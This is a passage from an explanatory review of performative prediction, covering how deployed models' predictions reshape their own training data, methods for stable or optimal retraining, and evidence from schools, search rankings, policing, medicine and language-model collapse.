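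The risk can also be convex when the reaction is much stronger. In one of Miller and colleagues' examples, the data are normally distributed around εθ and the loss is ½(z − θ)². The performative risk is then ½(ε − 1)²θ² plus a constant, which is convex for every ε. If ε is 2, each round of retraining doubles θ, even though the optimum is zero. Lee and Zrnic show that convexity is also easier to guarantee when a share α of the data does not react, because the lower limit on the curvature rises to γ − 2(1 − α)εβ.

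Without convexity, a local search may only find a point where the slope is zero. *Nonlinear Performative Prediction* (2025) notes this limit for methods that estimate the slope from trial deployments. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves a more favorable result for reinforcement learning in which the policy a system learns for choosing actions changes how its environment behaves. The objective in this setting is gradient dominant, meaning that the size of the slope limits how far a policy can be from optimal.

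### Trying out models

The most direct method is to deploy slightly altered versions of the current model, compare their losses and move in the better direction. This requires no knowledge of why people react. If the risk is convex, the method needs about d²/Δ² cases, according to Miller and colleagues, where d is the number of parameters and Δ is the acceptable excess risk. With ten parameters and a Δ of 0.01, that is about a million cases, ignoring constants. The developer has to keep changing the live model while collecting them.

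Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, reduce the cost by estimating the missing term of the gradient. Their method, performative gradient descent, assumes that the developer knows the general form of the data, for example a normal distribution whose mean depends on θ in an unknown way. It works as follows:

1. Deploy a model and estimate the mean from the resulting data.
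2. Compare the estimate with those from earlier deployments to see how the mean changes with θ.
3. Use this rate of change to calculate the second term, then take a step using both terms.

Suppose a shop can charge any price up to 5 and sells 6 minus the price. Retraining treats current sales as fixed, so it sets the price at 5 and earns 5. The best price is 3, which earns 9. A shop that has sold 2 at a price of 4 and 1.5 at a price of 4.5 can tell that it loses one sale for each unit it adds to the price. At 4.5, raising the price brings in 1.5 per unit of increase from existing sales but loses 4.5 from the drop in sales, so the shop would earn more by lowering the price. In a simulation by Izzo and colleagues with five goods, retraining likewise left every price at its maximum, while their method found the best prices.

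Their convergence proof assumes a smooth reaction and a convex performative risk, and all their experiments used synthetic data. The method also needs at least as many past deployments as the model has parameters. They consider this practical because many systems get updates every few days, but with quarterly releases, a model with 1,000 parameters would need 250 years for its first full estimate. Trials must also be long enough for people to adapt, which may take time. *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo and colleagues, 2021) addresses this problem.

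*Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback* (Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) does not need convexity. It measures performative regret, which is the amount by which a deployed model's performative risk exceeds the optimal model's, summed over every deployed model. Unlike ordinary regret, which compares models on the same data, performative regret scores the optimal model on the data it would have produced if deployed.

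Their method uses the fact that each deployment produces a whole set of data as well as a score. The developer can test any other model θ′ on the data from θ, and the reaction limits how much the result could change if θ′ were live:

DPR(θ, θ′) − Lε‖θ − θ′‖ ≤ PR(θ′) ≤ DPR(θ, θ′) + Lε‖θ − θ′‖

L is again the fastest rate at which the loss can change as the data change. For the original bank, L is 1 and ε is 0.5. Suppose the bank deploys a forecast of 20% and sees a loss of 0.16. On these loans, a forecast of 90% would have a loss of 0.65. The reaction could lower this by at most 0.35, to 0.30, which is still above 0.16, so the bank can rule out 90% without trying it. The same calculation rules out everything above 70%. If the bank then tries a forecast of 0% and sees a loss of 0.10, the only other candidates left are between 40% and 50%. A third trial, at 45%, rules those out.

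In each round, the full algorithm spreads trial models more finely over the remaining range and drops those that the bounds rule out. The developer must know an upper limit on the sensitivity in advance, and the method may deliberately deploy a poor model to learn about similar ones. The bank's third trial, for instance, raises the default rate to 32.5%. With many parameters, the method needs a very large number of trials. After T deployments, the guaranteed bound on the excess risk shrinks like T^(−1/(d+2)), where d is at most the number of parameters. If d is 10, halving the bound takes about 4,096 times as many deployments.

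### Modeling the reaction first

A developer who has some idea of how people react can use much less data. Lin and Zrnic (2023), in *Plug-in Performative Optimization*, analyze a procedure in which the developer first deploys a range of randomly chosen models and records the data from each. The developer then fits a simple model of the reaction to these records, such as a single number for how much people will give up for a better score. Finally, the developer calculates, without further deployments, which predictor would have the lowest risk if the fitted reaction were correct.

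The result can be wrong because the assumed form of the reaction is wrong (misspecification) or because the sample is small. Lin and Zrnic prove that the excess risk is at most twice the sum of these two errors. The sampling error shrinks like 1/√n for n cases, so halving it takes four times as many cases, but more data cannot remove the misspecification error.

They illustrate this with a coin that lands heads with probability 0.5 + μθ + ηθ² when the forecast is θ. The developer wrongly assumes a straight line, 0.5 + bθ, and fits b to trials with forecasts spread evenly between 0 and 1. If μ is 0.2 and η is 0.1 (illustrative values chosen here), the fitted b approaches 0.275 and the procedure recommends a forecast of 0.81. The optimal forecast is 1, with a risk of 0.200. The recommended forecast has a risk of 0.205, which is still lower than the 0.216 of the stable forecast reached by retraining,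 even though the developer's model of the reaction is wrong.

Miller and colleagues had earlier studied this approach for reactions that shift the data in proportion to θ. Their method needs about d/Δ cases when the data have about as many dimensions as the model, or roughly 1,000 in the example where trial and error needed a million. In Perdomo and colleagues' credit-scoring simulation, Miller's method converged after a few thousand cases when the reaction was weak, whereas trial and error had not fully converged after a million. The simulation gave modeling an advantage, because the simulated applicants reacted exactly as the method assumed.

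Lin and Zrnic acknowledge that their approach may be of little use to a developer who knows almost nothing about the reaction to the deployed model. They also warn that a coarse model of behavior can misrepresent some demographic groups and lead to unfair decisions.

### Trials that could injure people

For a shop, a bad trial means a few weeks of poor sales. A robotaxi company that wanted to learn how drivers react to firmer driving would have to try it on public roads. Random exploration would be worse, because some of the trial models would drive badly and endanger people, including road users who never agreed to take part. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner suggest borrowing methods from safe reinforcement learning that restrict exploration, but leave this for future work.

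A company could explore in a simulator instead. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that a developer who knows the distribution map well enough to simulate it can train a nearly optimal model without interacting with the real world. But the simulated drivers must react to new software as real drivers would, and the company was exploring to learn how real drivers react.

Existing records may contain some of the answer. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a method that treats the old model's prediction as one more feature and learns how outcomes depend on it. This can work if the old system randomized its predictions or sorted cases into a few categories. If the prediction was a continuous, fixed function of the features, a developer may not be able to tell from the records whether the prediction or the features caused the outcome. For example, a bank that had always charged similar applicants similar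 rates could not tell how much of their default risk came from the rate.

### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate two ways of lowering the performative risk. If φ is the model now in use and θ is its possible replacement, then

PR(θ) = DPR(φ, θ) + [ DPR(θ, θ) − DPR(φ, θ) ]

The first part is the new model's loss on current data. Lowering it is learning, the usual aim of machine learning. The part in brackets is the change in loss when people react to the new model, and lowering it is steering.

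If the original bank replaces its stable forecast of 20% with a forecast of 0, its loss on the current loans rises from 0.16 to 0.20, but it falls to 0.10 once borrowers react. The whole improvement comes from steering, and borrowers benefit too, because fewer of them default. The harsher bank also lowers its loss by steering when it moves from a forecast of 0 to one of 100%, but it ruins all its customers. Both banks lower their loss by making customers more predictable, and squared loss doesn't measure whether those customers are better off.

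A robotaxi company would face the same choice. If its cars drove so aggressively that nobody dared to pull in ahead of them, its predictions of other drivers might become very accurate, but few people would say the cars drove better.

How much a company can gain from steering depends on how much influence it has. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, measure this influence by how far a firm could move its users' outcomes by changing its algorithm. For a population U and a set F of possible changes, performative power is

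P = max over f in F of the average over u in U of E[ dist(z(u), z_f(u)) ]

Here z(u) is person u's data under the current algorithm, z_f(u) is what that data would be under change f, and dist is a distance measure chosen to suit the question. Both values describe the same moment, so changes in the data that would have happened anyway do not count. Formally, the maximum is a supremum.

Under suitable conditions, the best model for current data has a performative risk at most ξP above the optimum, where P is the firm's performative power and ξ depends on how fast the loss changes with the data. A firm with no performative power therefore cannot gain from steering. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such a firm to a seller too small to influence the market price. In a simple economic model, a monopoly has the most power, personalized predictions increase power, and two competing firms with interchangeable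 services have none. Real services are rarely interchangeable. Researchers can estimate an actual firm's power from experiments, as they have for online search.

The result depends on who is in the population. Suppose 1% of a city's drivers are near a robotaxi, and a firmer driving policy would change the gap those drivers accept by two meters and affect nobody else. If this is the largest effect the company could have, the company's power is two meters averaged over the nearby drivers, but two centimeters averaged over all the city's drivers.

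### Should anyone look for an optimum?

Miller and colleagues treat performativity as an optimization problem, and their best argument is that a developer influences people whether or not anyone plans it. They recognize that accuracy alone is the wrong goal for a lender, and propose adding a penalty for undesirable data to the loss. For the harsher bank, a penalty of more than about 0.11 per default makes 0% the best forecast instead of 100%. But retraining still leads to universal default, because the penalty doesn't depend on the bank's forecast and so is the same for every model on any fixed set of loans. To avoid this, the bank has to anticipate how its customers will react.

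De Unánue and Sobrino (2026), in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, argue that performativity is the normal condition of any model that informs decisions about people, not a technical challenge to solve. In their view, a model forms a single changing system with the staff who use it, the organization around them and the people it affects, so the optimum moves while the developer is looking for it. They want institutions to stay engaged with a model instead of searching for an equilibrium, and to keep checking, after deployment as well as before, whether it does better than current practice. One of their examples is a system for reducing pretrial detention, whose developers compared it with the court services' existing rule for setting priorities.

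They also argue that the choice of objective is political and belongs to the people with a stake in the outcome, who may change their minds as the system changes. This argument is hard to answer from within the theory, because the mathematics can be used to find the best forecast for a given penalty on defaults, but not to determine how bad a default is or who should decide. Sometimes an institution wants its predictions to fail. For example, a school that identifies students at risk of dropping out makes its forecasts less accurate when it helps those students graduate.

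Their alternative still faces the technical problem. To know whether a new model improves on current practice, an institution must estimate what would have happened without it, which requires the same knowledge of people's reactions. De Unánue and Sobrino partly concede this. To evaluate a model that changes its own test conditions, they recommend combining performative stability with continuous monitoring and with governance bodies that can revise the objectives. Their paper sets out a philosophical program that draws on earlier projects, and it does not test whether institutions that work this way get better results.

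The two positions are compatible on most points, since an institution could choose the penalty, let developers optimize for it and review both regularly. They differ mainly on whether people's reactions stay the same for long enough to make an optimum worth finding. All the methods above except the one for gradual reactions assume that a model produces the same data whenever it is deployed, so what the developer learned from the first trial still holds after the last.

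## What if people remember, or several systems are deployed at once?

The distribution map of Perdomo and colleagues always gives the same data for the same model, so it cannot represent people's memory of earlier models. As Kehrenberg and colleagues explain, people in this framework react to each model as if nobody had ever deployed another.

Learning, habit and reputation all break this rule. When a bank changes its lending criteria, few applicants know about it in the first month. A year later, many more may have adjusted their payment patterns, even though the model is the same. Habits can also outlast the model that created them. Customers who learned to keep their card balances low may continue to do so after the bank stops rewarding it. A bad reputation can last too, so drivers may ignore a navigation app that has often sent them into traffic jams, even after an update makes its forecasts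 accurate. Similarly, drivers who are used to robotaxis giving way may keep cutting in after a software update makes the cars yield less often.

### Data that depend on the last round

Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, replace the distribution map with a transition map, Tr. If the last round's distribution was d_{t−1} and the developer now deploys θ_t, the next distribution is

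d_t = Tr(d_{t−1}; θ_t)

Earlier models matter because they shaped d_{t−1}. The sensitivity ε now limits two effects, that of the last distribution and that of the model:

W₁(Tr(d; θ), Tr(d′; θ′)) ≤ ε·W₁(d, d′) + ε‖θ − θ′‖

If ε is below 1 and the developer keeps the same model in place, the data approach a single long-run distribution, whatever they looked like at the start. If ε is 1 or more, the data may alternate between two distributions forever, even if the model never changes. A stable pair is a model and its long-run distribution, where the model is the best fit to that distribution.

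Brown and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a unique stable pair if

ε(1 + β/γ) < 1

If two histories have data a distance A apart and models a distance B apart, then after one round their data are at most ε(A + B) apart. Retraining on these data gives models at most β/γ times as far apart as the data. The sum of the two distances is therefore at most ε(1 + β/γ) times its previous value, so retraining is a contraction if this factor is below 1.

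With squared loss, where β and γ are equal, the limit on ε is 0.5 instead of 1. Brown and colleagues give an example that shows this limit is necessary. In it, the next outcome is 1 + εy + εθ, where y is the last outcome. Retraining sets θ equal to y, so the next outcome is 1 + 2εy. If ε is 0.6, each change in the outcome is 20% larger than the one before.

The limit looks stricter than the original one mainly because ε now measures a single round. A change in the model moves the data by up to ε in the first round, up to a further ε² in the second, ε³ in the third, and so on. These shifts sum to ε/(1 − ε), which is the sensitivity of the long-run distribution. The original condition requires that sensitivity times β/γ to be below 1, and substituting ε/(1 − ε) gives exactly the condition of Brown and colleagues.

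Brown and colleagues define the optimal model as the one with the lowest loss on its own long-run distribution. They prove that its distance from any stable model is at most 2Lε/(γ(1 − ε)), which is the original bound with the long-run sensitivity again replacing ε.

### When people adapt slowly

Suppose the hypothetical bank's customers can cover part of the surcharge from savings at first, so that the default rate closes only 20% of the distance to its eventual level in each round. The eventual rate is still 0.10 + 0.5p, which has a sensitivity of 0.5. Brown and colleagues call this kind of response geometric decay:

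d_t = 0.8·d_{t−1} + 0.2·D(θ_t)

The bank first predicts a default rate of 10%. This forecast would eventually produce a rate of 15%, but after one round the rate has risen only to 11%. The bank retrains and predicts 11%, and the rate rises to 11.9%. The stable forecast is still 20%, but each round now closes 10% of the remaining gap instead of 50%. After ten rounds the default rate is 16.5%, and 35% of the original gap remains. Without memory, only 0.1% of it would remain.

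The convergence theorem does not cover this example. The next distribution depends on the last one with a strength of 0.8, so ε must be at least 0.8, and 0.8 × (1 + 1) = 1.6 is above the theorem's limit of 1. The theorem's condition is stricter than necessary here because it uses one number to limit the effects of both the last distribution and the model. With separate limits of 0.8 for the last distribution and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 for the model, the same kind of argument gives a contraction factor of 0.9.

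Slow adaptation also makes short trials misleading. A bank that had charged no surcharge and then tried a forecast of 10% for one round would see defaults rise by one percentage point instead of the eventual five. It would estimate the sensitivity at 0.1 and calculate that a forecast of 6.25% has the lowest risk, although the best forecast in the long run is zero.

One remedy, which Brown and colleagues call delayed retraining, is to wait until people have adjusted to each model before retraining. This requires fewer retrained models but usually takes more time. If the bank waited eleven rounds before retraining, 54% of the distance to the stable forecast would remain, compared with 31% if it had retrained every round.

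Brown and colleagues found the same tradeoff in a simulation with three groups of borrowers, each a copy of the credit records that Perdomo and colleagues used. One group reacted to the current model, one to the previous model and one to the model before that. Waiting three rounds between updates led to fewer retrainings at the two lower sensitivities, but convergence took more rounds in every setting they tried.

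Over the first ten rounds at the middle sensitivity, the best-informed group also received 2.37% more favorable predictions than the worst-informed group. Brown and colleagues had conjectured that waiting would reduce this gap, but with waiting it was still 2.09%. The borrowers' reactions were simulated, so these numbers illustrate how slow access to information can disadvantage a group, but not how large the effect is among real borrowers.

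### When slow adaptation helps

Memory slows retraining when predictions are self-fulfilling, but it can stabilize retraining when people overreact in the opposite direction. Suppose the trip that lasts 40 minutes in the rain eventually gets 1.5 minutes shorter for each minute the forecast exceeds 30, because so many drivers avoid the route. The stable forecast is then 34 minutes.

If drivers react fully and immediately, a forecast of 40 minutes leads to a trip of 25 minutes. The next forecast is 25, which leads to a trip of 47.5, and the forecast after that is 47.5, which leads to a trip of 13.75. The error changes sign and grows by half each time, so retraining diverges.

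Now suppose drivers close only 20% of the distance to their eventual response in each round. After the forecast of 40 minutes, the trip takes 37. The next forecasts lead to trips of 35.5 and 34.75 minutes, so the error halves every round. In general, if retraining without memory multiplies the error by r, and people close a share δ of the distance each round, the factor becomes

1 − δ(1 − r)

With r = −1.5 and δ = 0.2, this is 0.5. When δ is 0.2, retraining converges for any r between −9 and 1, compared with −1 to 1 without memory. The upper limit doesn't change, so slow adaptation cannot make retraining converge when the response is self-fulfilling with r above 1.

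Delayed retraining would be a mistake in this example, because if the developer waited eight or more rounds between updates, drivers would have time to overreact and the forecasts would diverge again. Whether to wait therefore depends on the direction of the response, which the developer may not know.

### Optimizing while people are still adapting

Developers can retrain to look for a stable model, but they may want the model with the best long-run result. *Decision-Dependent Stochastic Optimization* (He, Bolognani and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem when each person's state depends on their previous state, the current decision and a fixed personal trait. One of its examples is a political party that adjusts its positions to opinion polls while those positions gradually change voters' opinions. The party cares about what voters will think at the next election, but polls measure only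 their current opinions.

They first limit how far the current data can lag behind the long-run distribution. In the simplest case, with one number per person, let c be the share of the distance that remains after each round, and let s be how far a new decision moves the long-run state. Then

new lag ≤ c × (old lag + s)

If c = 0.8 and a developer's updates never move the long-run state by more than one unit per round, the data will eventually lag that state by at most four units. Smaller updates reduce the lag in proportion, so a developer who changes the model gradually can treat current data as a rough substitute for long-run data.

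Their algorithm takes small steps using both terms of the gradient. The second term is based on how the decision will change people's long-run states, so it requires an estimate of the long-run sensitivity, but not a full model of how people change. He and colleagues prove that the average squared slope of the long-run objective shrinks like 1/√T after T rounds, the same rate as ordinary stochastic gradient descent on fixed data. Because the objective may not be convex, the algorithm may still end at a point that isn't the best.

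Their main theory and that of Brown and colleagues both assume that the past eventually stops mattering. This is plausible for a borrower's savings but less so for trust. If a company's first product injured people, some customers might never return, however good the next version was. The same model could have different long-run results depending on what came before it. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that an institution has no clear way to verify that people follow a fixed transition map, let alone to check how sensitive it is.

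*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* drops these assumptions and lets the data in each round depend in any way on every model deployed so far. Farina and Perdomo prove that a no-regret method still produces a stable sequence, meaning that no fixed model would have had a noticeably lower average loss on the data that actually arrived. The proof is almost the same as for stable mixtures.

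The conclusion is weaker in this more general setting, because the next round's data may depend on the whole history. The guarantee therefore covers only the rounds that have already happened, whereas without memory a developer can keep using the stable mixture and expect the same kind of data.

### Several learners on the same data

People also react to more than one system. Drivers compare navigation apps, and students write applications with several universities in mind. *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) gives each firm i its own distribution map, D_i(θ₁, …, θ_n), which depends on the models of all n firms. A performatively stable equilibrium is a set of models in which each firm's model is the best fit to the data that all the models together produce.

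When each firm's loss depends only on its own model and data, Narang and colleagues prove that there is exactly one such equilibrium, and that repeated retraining converges to it, if

√( Σ (ε_i β_i / γ_i)² ) < 1

The sum is over all the firms, and ε_i limits how far firm i's data move when the combined list of all firms' parameters changes by one unit. The condition gets harder to meet as more firms join. If each firm's ratio is 0.5, the condition holds for three firms but not for four.

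Two firms can destabilize each other even if each would be stable alone. Suppose two navigation apps forecast the same rainy trip, and each minute above 30 in either forecast takes 0.6 minutes off the actual time. If one app keeps its forecast at 40 minutes and only the other retrains, the second app's error shrinks by 40% per round. If both start at 40 and retrain, the trip takes 28 minutes, then 42.4, then 25.1. The errors grow by 20% per round because drivers respond to two forecasts that move together. The expression on the left of the condition is 1.2 here. An engineer who tested one app while the other's forecast stayed fixed would wrongly conclude that retraining was safe.

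Farina and Perdomo show that firms can avoid this condition too. If every firm runs a no-regret method on its own data, the mixture of their successive models is stable for each of them, however many firms there are and however strongly people react. But the mixture is over whole rounds, so to reproduce it the firms would all have to draw their models from the same round, which competitors would have little reason to arrange.

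### Stable for each firm, worse for both

At a Nash equilibrium, each firm accounts for its own influence on the data, which it ignores at a stable equilibrium, and no firm can lower its performative risk by changing only its own model. Narang and colleagues prove that there is a single Nash equilibrium under stricter conditions. If the curvature is the same for all firms, the expression above must be below one half, and the reaction must satisfy a condition similar to mixture dominance.

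Neither equilibrium has to be the best joint outcome, the one with the lowest total loss. Suppose two ride-hailing firms can each charge up to 5 per ride. Each firm sells 6 rides, minus 2 for each unit of its own price, plus 1 for each unit of its competitor's price. Each firm's loss is the negative of its revenue.

| Outcome | Price at each firm | Rides sold by each firm | Revenue of each firm |
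|---|---|---|---|
| Stable equilibrium | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Nash equilibrium | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Best joint outcome | 3 | 3 | 9 |

As in the single-shop example, retraining raises prices to the maximum, and both firms lose most of their customers. At the Nash equilibrium, each firm knows that it would lose rides if it raised its price. Both would earn more if they both charged 3, but either firm could then raise its revenue to 10.1 by cutting its price to 2.25, which would reduce its competitor's revenue to 6.75.

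"Best" here means best for the two firms. Passengers would prefer the Nash equilibrium, which has lower prices and more rides, and a competition regulator would probably treat an agreement to charge 3 as price fixing. Everyone is worse off at the stable equilibrium than under either alternative.

Narang and colleagues compared the three outcomes in a simulation based on records of Uber and Lyft rides from eleven locations in Boston. Each firm maximized its revenue minus a small penalty for large price changes. The Nash equilibrium achieved about 90% of the best joint result and the stable equilibrium about 83%, a much smaller difference than in the example above. They took baseline demand from the ride records but assumed how riders react to prices, using a rule of thumb that a 50% price increase cuts demand by 75%. How the two equilibria compare in general is an open question.

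Other tests had firms ignore some of these effects. If one firm ignored all reactions to prices while its competitor took them into account, the competitor earned more than at the Nash equilibrium. If a firm considered its own effect on demand but overlooked its competitor's, both firms earned less.

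## Has this feedback been measured in deployed AI systems other than cars?

The ride-hailing and credit simulations used assumptions about how people react. Evidence of real reactions is harder to get, because records from a deployed model do not show what would have happened without the model.

### Separating the model's effect from other causes

The bank cannot isolate its model's effect by comparing default rates before and after launch, because a recession, for example, could change those rates too. The bank also has to separate the effect of its surcharge from the risk that applicants already posed.

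Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, worked out when existing records are enough to do this. In their causal model, a person's features X affect the outcome Y directly and also through the prediction Ŷ. They want to know

M(x, ŷ) = E[ Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ) ]

This is the average outcome for people with features x if somebody set their prediction to ŷ. The "do" marks an intervention. A developer who knew M could calculate the outcomes under any new model by plugging in its predictions.

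No one can work out M from the records if the prediction is always the same function of the features. Suppose the default rate is αx + βŷ, where x measures an applicant's debt, and the bank always predicts ŷ = 0.5x. If the records show a default rate of 0.6x, they fit equally well whether the prediction has no effect (α = 0.6, β = 0) or a strong one (α = 0.1, β = 1).

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify three situations in which the records do contain the answer:

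- **Random predictions.** If the bank adds a random amount to each prediction, applicants with the same debt get different predictions, and any systematic difference in their default rates comes from the prediction. The bank can then assess any new model whose predictions stay within the range it has tried.
- **A complicated model.** If the bank's formula is curved and the direct effect of debt is a straight line, any curve in the default rates must come from the prediction. This requires knowing that the direct effect is straight, which the records cannot confirm.
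- **Predictions in categories.** Applicants just above and just below a cutoff are nearly alike but get different predictions. A jump in outcomes at the cutoff is therefore evidence of an effect. Conclusions about applicants further away require the effects of features and predictions to simply add up.

The tests of the method used census records, with real features but simulated outcomes. In all three situations, a model that used the old prediction as an extra feature did as well on a new deployment as a model trained on that deployment's own data. When none of the conditions held, adding the old prediction made the errors larger. These tests show that the method works if its assumptions are true. It assumes that people do not change their features in response to the model, and that one person's prediction does not affect another's outcome. It also requires developers to store their predictions,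 which public datasets rarely include.

### Testing for a loop in live data

*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test called CheckerBoard for developers who don't know whether their model affects the data. The test divides the range of one feature into bands and temporarily replaces the model's predictions with 1 in one band, 0 in the next, and so on. After a set number of cases, it swaps the 1s and 0s. If approving one kind of loan application attracts more of the same kind, those applications should become more common while the test approves them. An outside trend would not normally reverse each time the predictions are swapped.

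In simulations where correct predictions made similar cases rarer, the test detected the feedback in 4% of runs at the weakest strength, 50% at ten times that strength and 100% at a hundred times. In runs without feedback, the test gave false alarms at rates between 0% and 20% across experiments. Gower-Winter and colleagues call this low, but they used a 1% significance level, so a rate near 20% suggests that the test is unreliable in some settings.

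They also added artificial feedback to three real datasets. CheckerBoard nearly always detected the feedback in water quality and loan records unless it was very weak. It failed on credit card records, where only 0.172% of cases belonged to the rarer class. Nobody has yet tried the method on a deployed system, which would require giving some people predictions that the developer knows may be wrong. The test also has to run before the model becomes stable, because after that the data no longer change, even though the model still influences them.

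### School dropout warnings in Wisconsin

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System had cutoffs that make it possible to measure this feedback. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the system ran from 2012 to 2023. It estimated each middle-school student's chance of graduating on time and labeled the student as low, moderate or high risk. A successful warning would help the student graduate on time and so prevent the outcome it predicted.

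Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, compared students whose scores were within 0.01 of a cutoff:

| Comparison | Change in on-time graduation | 95% confidence interval | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk instead of moderate-risk label | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 | 1,888 |
| Moderate-risk instead of low-risk label | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 | 2,746 |

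Both estimates suggest that the labels helped, but neither rules out zero effect. For the high-risk label, the p-value is 0.17, so a label with no effect would produce a difference at least this large about one time in six. A second test checked whether the scores helped predict graduation once all the other features were known, and it was also inconclusive.

Later theory papers have presented the result as more certain than it is. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* cites the study as empirical evidence of a jump at the cutoff and describes the difference as large. The data are compatible with a large jump but also with no jump.

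The effect may be uncertain partly because schools did not have to act on the labels. The state recommended that they look at high-risk students first, and about two-thirds of districts logged in to see the scores each year. But *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* notes that nobody systematically recorded what help students received. The comparison also measures only how a label affects students near a cutoff, not the effect of the whole system. Perdomo and colleagues describe an earlier randomized trial of warning systems in 73 schools, in which chronic absence fell slightly after one year but the other measured outcomes did not change.

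Even a real jump of 4.8 points would cause the threshold problem described earlier for only some students. The cutoff was a graduation probability of 78.5%, so if forecasts were accurate and this were the only cutoff, the affected students would be those whose chance of graduating without the label was between 73.7% and 78.5%.

Any cycle of adding and removing labels would also be slow. The state trained new models every year, but only on students whose graduation outcomes it already knew. The eighth-grade model for 2020–21 was trained on students who were in eighth grade from 2011–12 to 2015–16. A label therefore took about five years, nearly half the system's lifetime, to affect the training data. The study does not examine whether successive models converged.

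### Search rankings

The evidence for search engines is stronger because it comes from a randomized experiment on real searches. For *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) recruited 85 people to use a browser extension for up to five months. For each search, the extension randomly either left the results page unchanged or rearranged it, for example by swapping the first two results. It hid the page until the change was complete, so participants never saw the original order. After cleaning, the data contained 45,625 clicks, almost 99% of them on Google.

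Google's top result received 43% of clicks in its usual position and 24% when it swapped places with the second result. Swapping it with the third result lowered its share by 27 percentage points. These figures give a lower limit on the search engine's performative power, since Google could make larger changes. On the 3.2% of searches where shopping boxes appeared, the boxes, ads and a one-place drop together reduced the top result's clicks by 66%.

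The experiment also provides rare evidence about stability. In every order tested, the top result received the most clicks on average. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt conclude that all of these rankings are close to performatively stable, as long as the only alternatives are reorderings that are the same for everyone. An engine that sorted results by average clicks would keep a swap, even one that put a worse result first. Google's usual top result attracted more clicks in first place than its replacements did, which suggests that the original order was better, but click data from a single ranking would not show this.

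The researchers recruited participants personally, so the exact percentages may not apply to all users, although the European Commission had reported a similar effect for a two-place drop in the United Kingdom. The Bing results come from only about 600 searches. The experiment measured immediate clicks and did not observe any retraining of Google's ranking system. Agarwal and Sen (2026) use a similar browser extension in a field experiment that randomly removes Google's AI-generated summaries to measure their effect on visits to other websites.

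### Predictive policing

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to decide where to send officers. Officers find crime only where they patrol, so the crimes they record can make the software send them back to the same places. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017), the best-known analysis of this loop, models it mathematically but does not measure it.

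In the model, an urn contains red balls for area A and black balls for area B. Each day, a randomly drawn ball determines which area a police officer visits. The ball goes back into the urn, and if the officer discovers a crime, another ball of the same color goes in too. If both areas have the same crime rate, the long-run share of patrols depends on the initial balls and on chance, so it doesn't reliably reflect the equal rates. If the rates are 10% in A and 11% in B, the share of patrols in B eventually approaches 100%.

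The drift toward B is inevitable but slow. If the urn starts with 100 balls of each color, then, ignoring chance, the number of red balls grows like the number of black balls raised to the power 10/11. Reaching two black balls for each red one takes about 2.9 million visits. With such similar crime rates, chance and biased initial records would probably matter more in practice than this drift.

Crimes that residents report also weaken the loop, because reports arrive whether or not an officer is present. If the crime rate is 10% in area A and 11% in area B, A should get 47.6% of patrols. The formula of Ensign and colleagues gives A 46.4% if reports and officers' discoveries have equal weight, and 37.6% if discoveries have nine times the weight of reports.

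Ensign and colleagues describe an earlier simulation of drug policing in Oakland, California, in which a commercial program called PredPol repeatedly sent police to the same neighborhoods. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) used crime records from Baltimore and found feedback loops over 300 simulated days. The simulated Baltimore patrols concentrated mostly in White neighborhoods, especially downtown. PredPol amplified bias faster than simpler methods based on crime hot spots, but was fairer and more accurate on average. The two simulations suggest that the direction of the bias depends on the city and the records used. Neither shows how a real department's patrols changed after it adopted the software.

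### Medical predictions

Hospitals use predictions to choose treatments, so a model can harm patients and still score as accurate. Fybish and Susnjak contrast two examples. When a model predicts that a patient will probably return to the hospital, staff may provide follow-up care that prevents the return. When a model predicts that a patient will probably die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, which causes the death.

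The second case can look like success, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that with treatment, 40% of one group of patients die and 10% of another group of the same size. A model trained on these records predicts both rates correctly. Doctors then stop treating patients whose predicted risk is above 30%, and deaths in the first group rise to 80%. This widens the gap between the groups' death rates, which raises the model's AUC from 0.70 to 0.85. The AUC is a common measure of accuracy, defined as the chance that a patient who died had a higher predicted risk than one who survived, counting ties as half. Retraining would raise the first group's predicted risk to 80%, which is accurate and stable, and the doctors would continue to withhold treatment.

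Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) analyze this problem formally in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. They characterize a set of models that harm patients when doctors use them but still do well at separating high-risk from low-risk patients after deployment. They also show that in their setting, a model whose predicted rates are correct both before and after deployment has not changed the outcomes, and so has not improved anyone's decisions. A hospital therefore needs to compare patients' outcomes with and without the model, preferably in a randomized trial, rather than judge the model by its accuracy alone. They show that such harm is possible but do not measure how often it happens in hospitals.

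### Language models trained on generated text

A language model learns from human writing to predict the next word. If people publish text that the model wrote, developers may collect it as training data for the next model. Repeating this process can cause model collapse, a loss of quality and variety.

In the extreme case, each new model is trained only on the previous model's output. With unlimited text, the best fit to a model's output is the model itself, so every model is stable, including bad ones. Retraining does not bring different models closer together or move them back toward human writing.

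Sampling errors accumulate when each model learns from limited text. Suppose a word makes up one in a thousand words, and each model learns word frequencies from 1,000 words written by its predecessor. The word has a 37% chance of being missing from the first sample. If it is, the new model never uses it, and neither does any later one. Real training sets are far larger, but they also contain much rarer facts and phrases.

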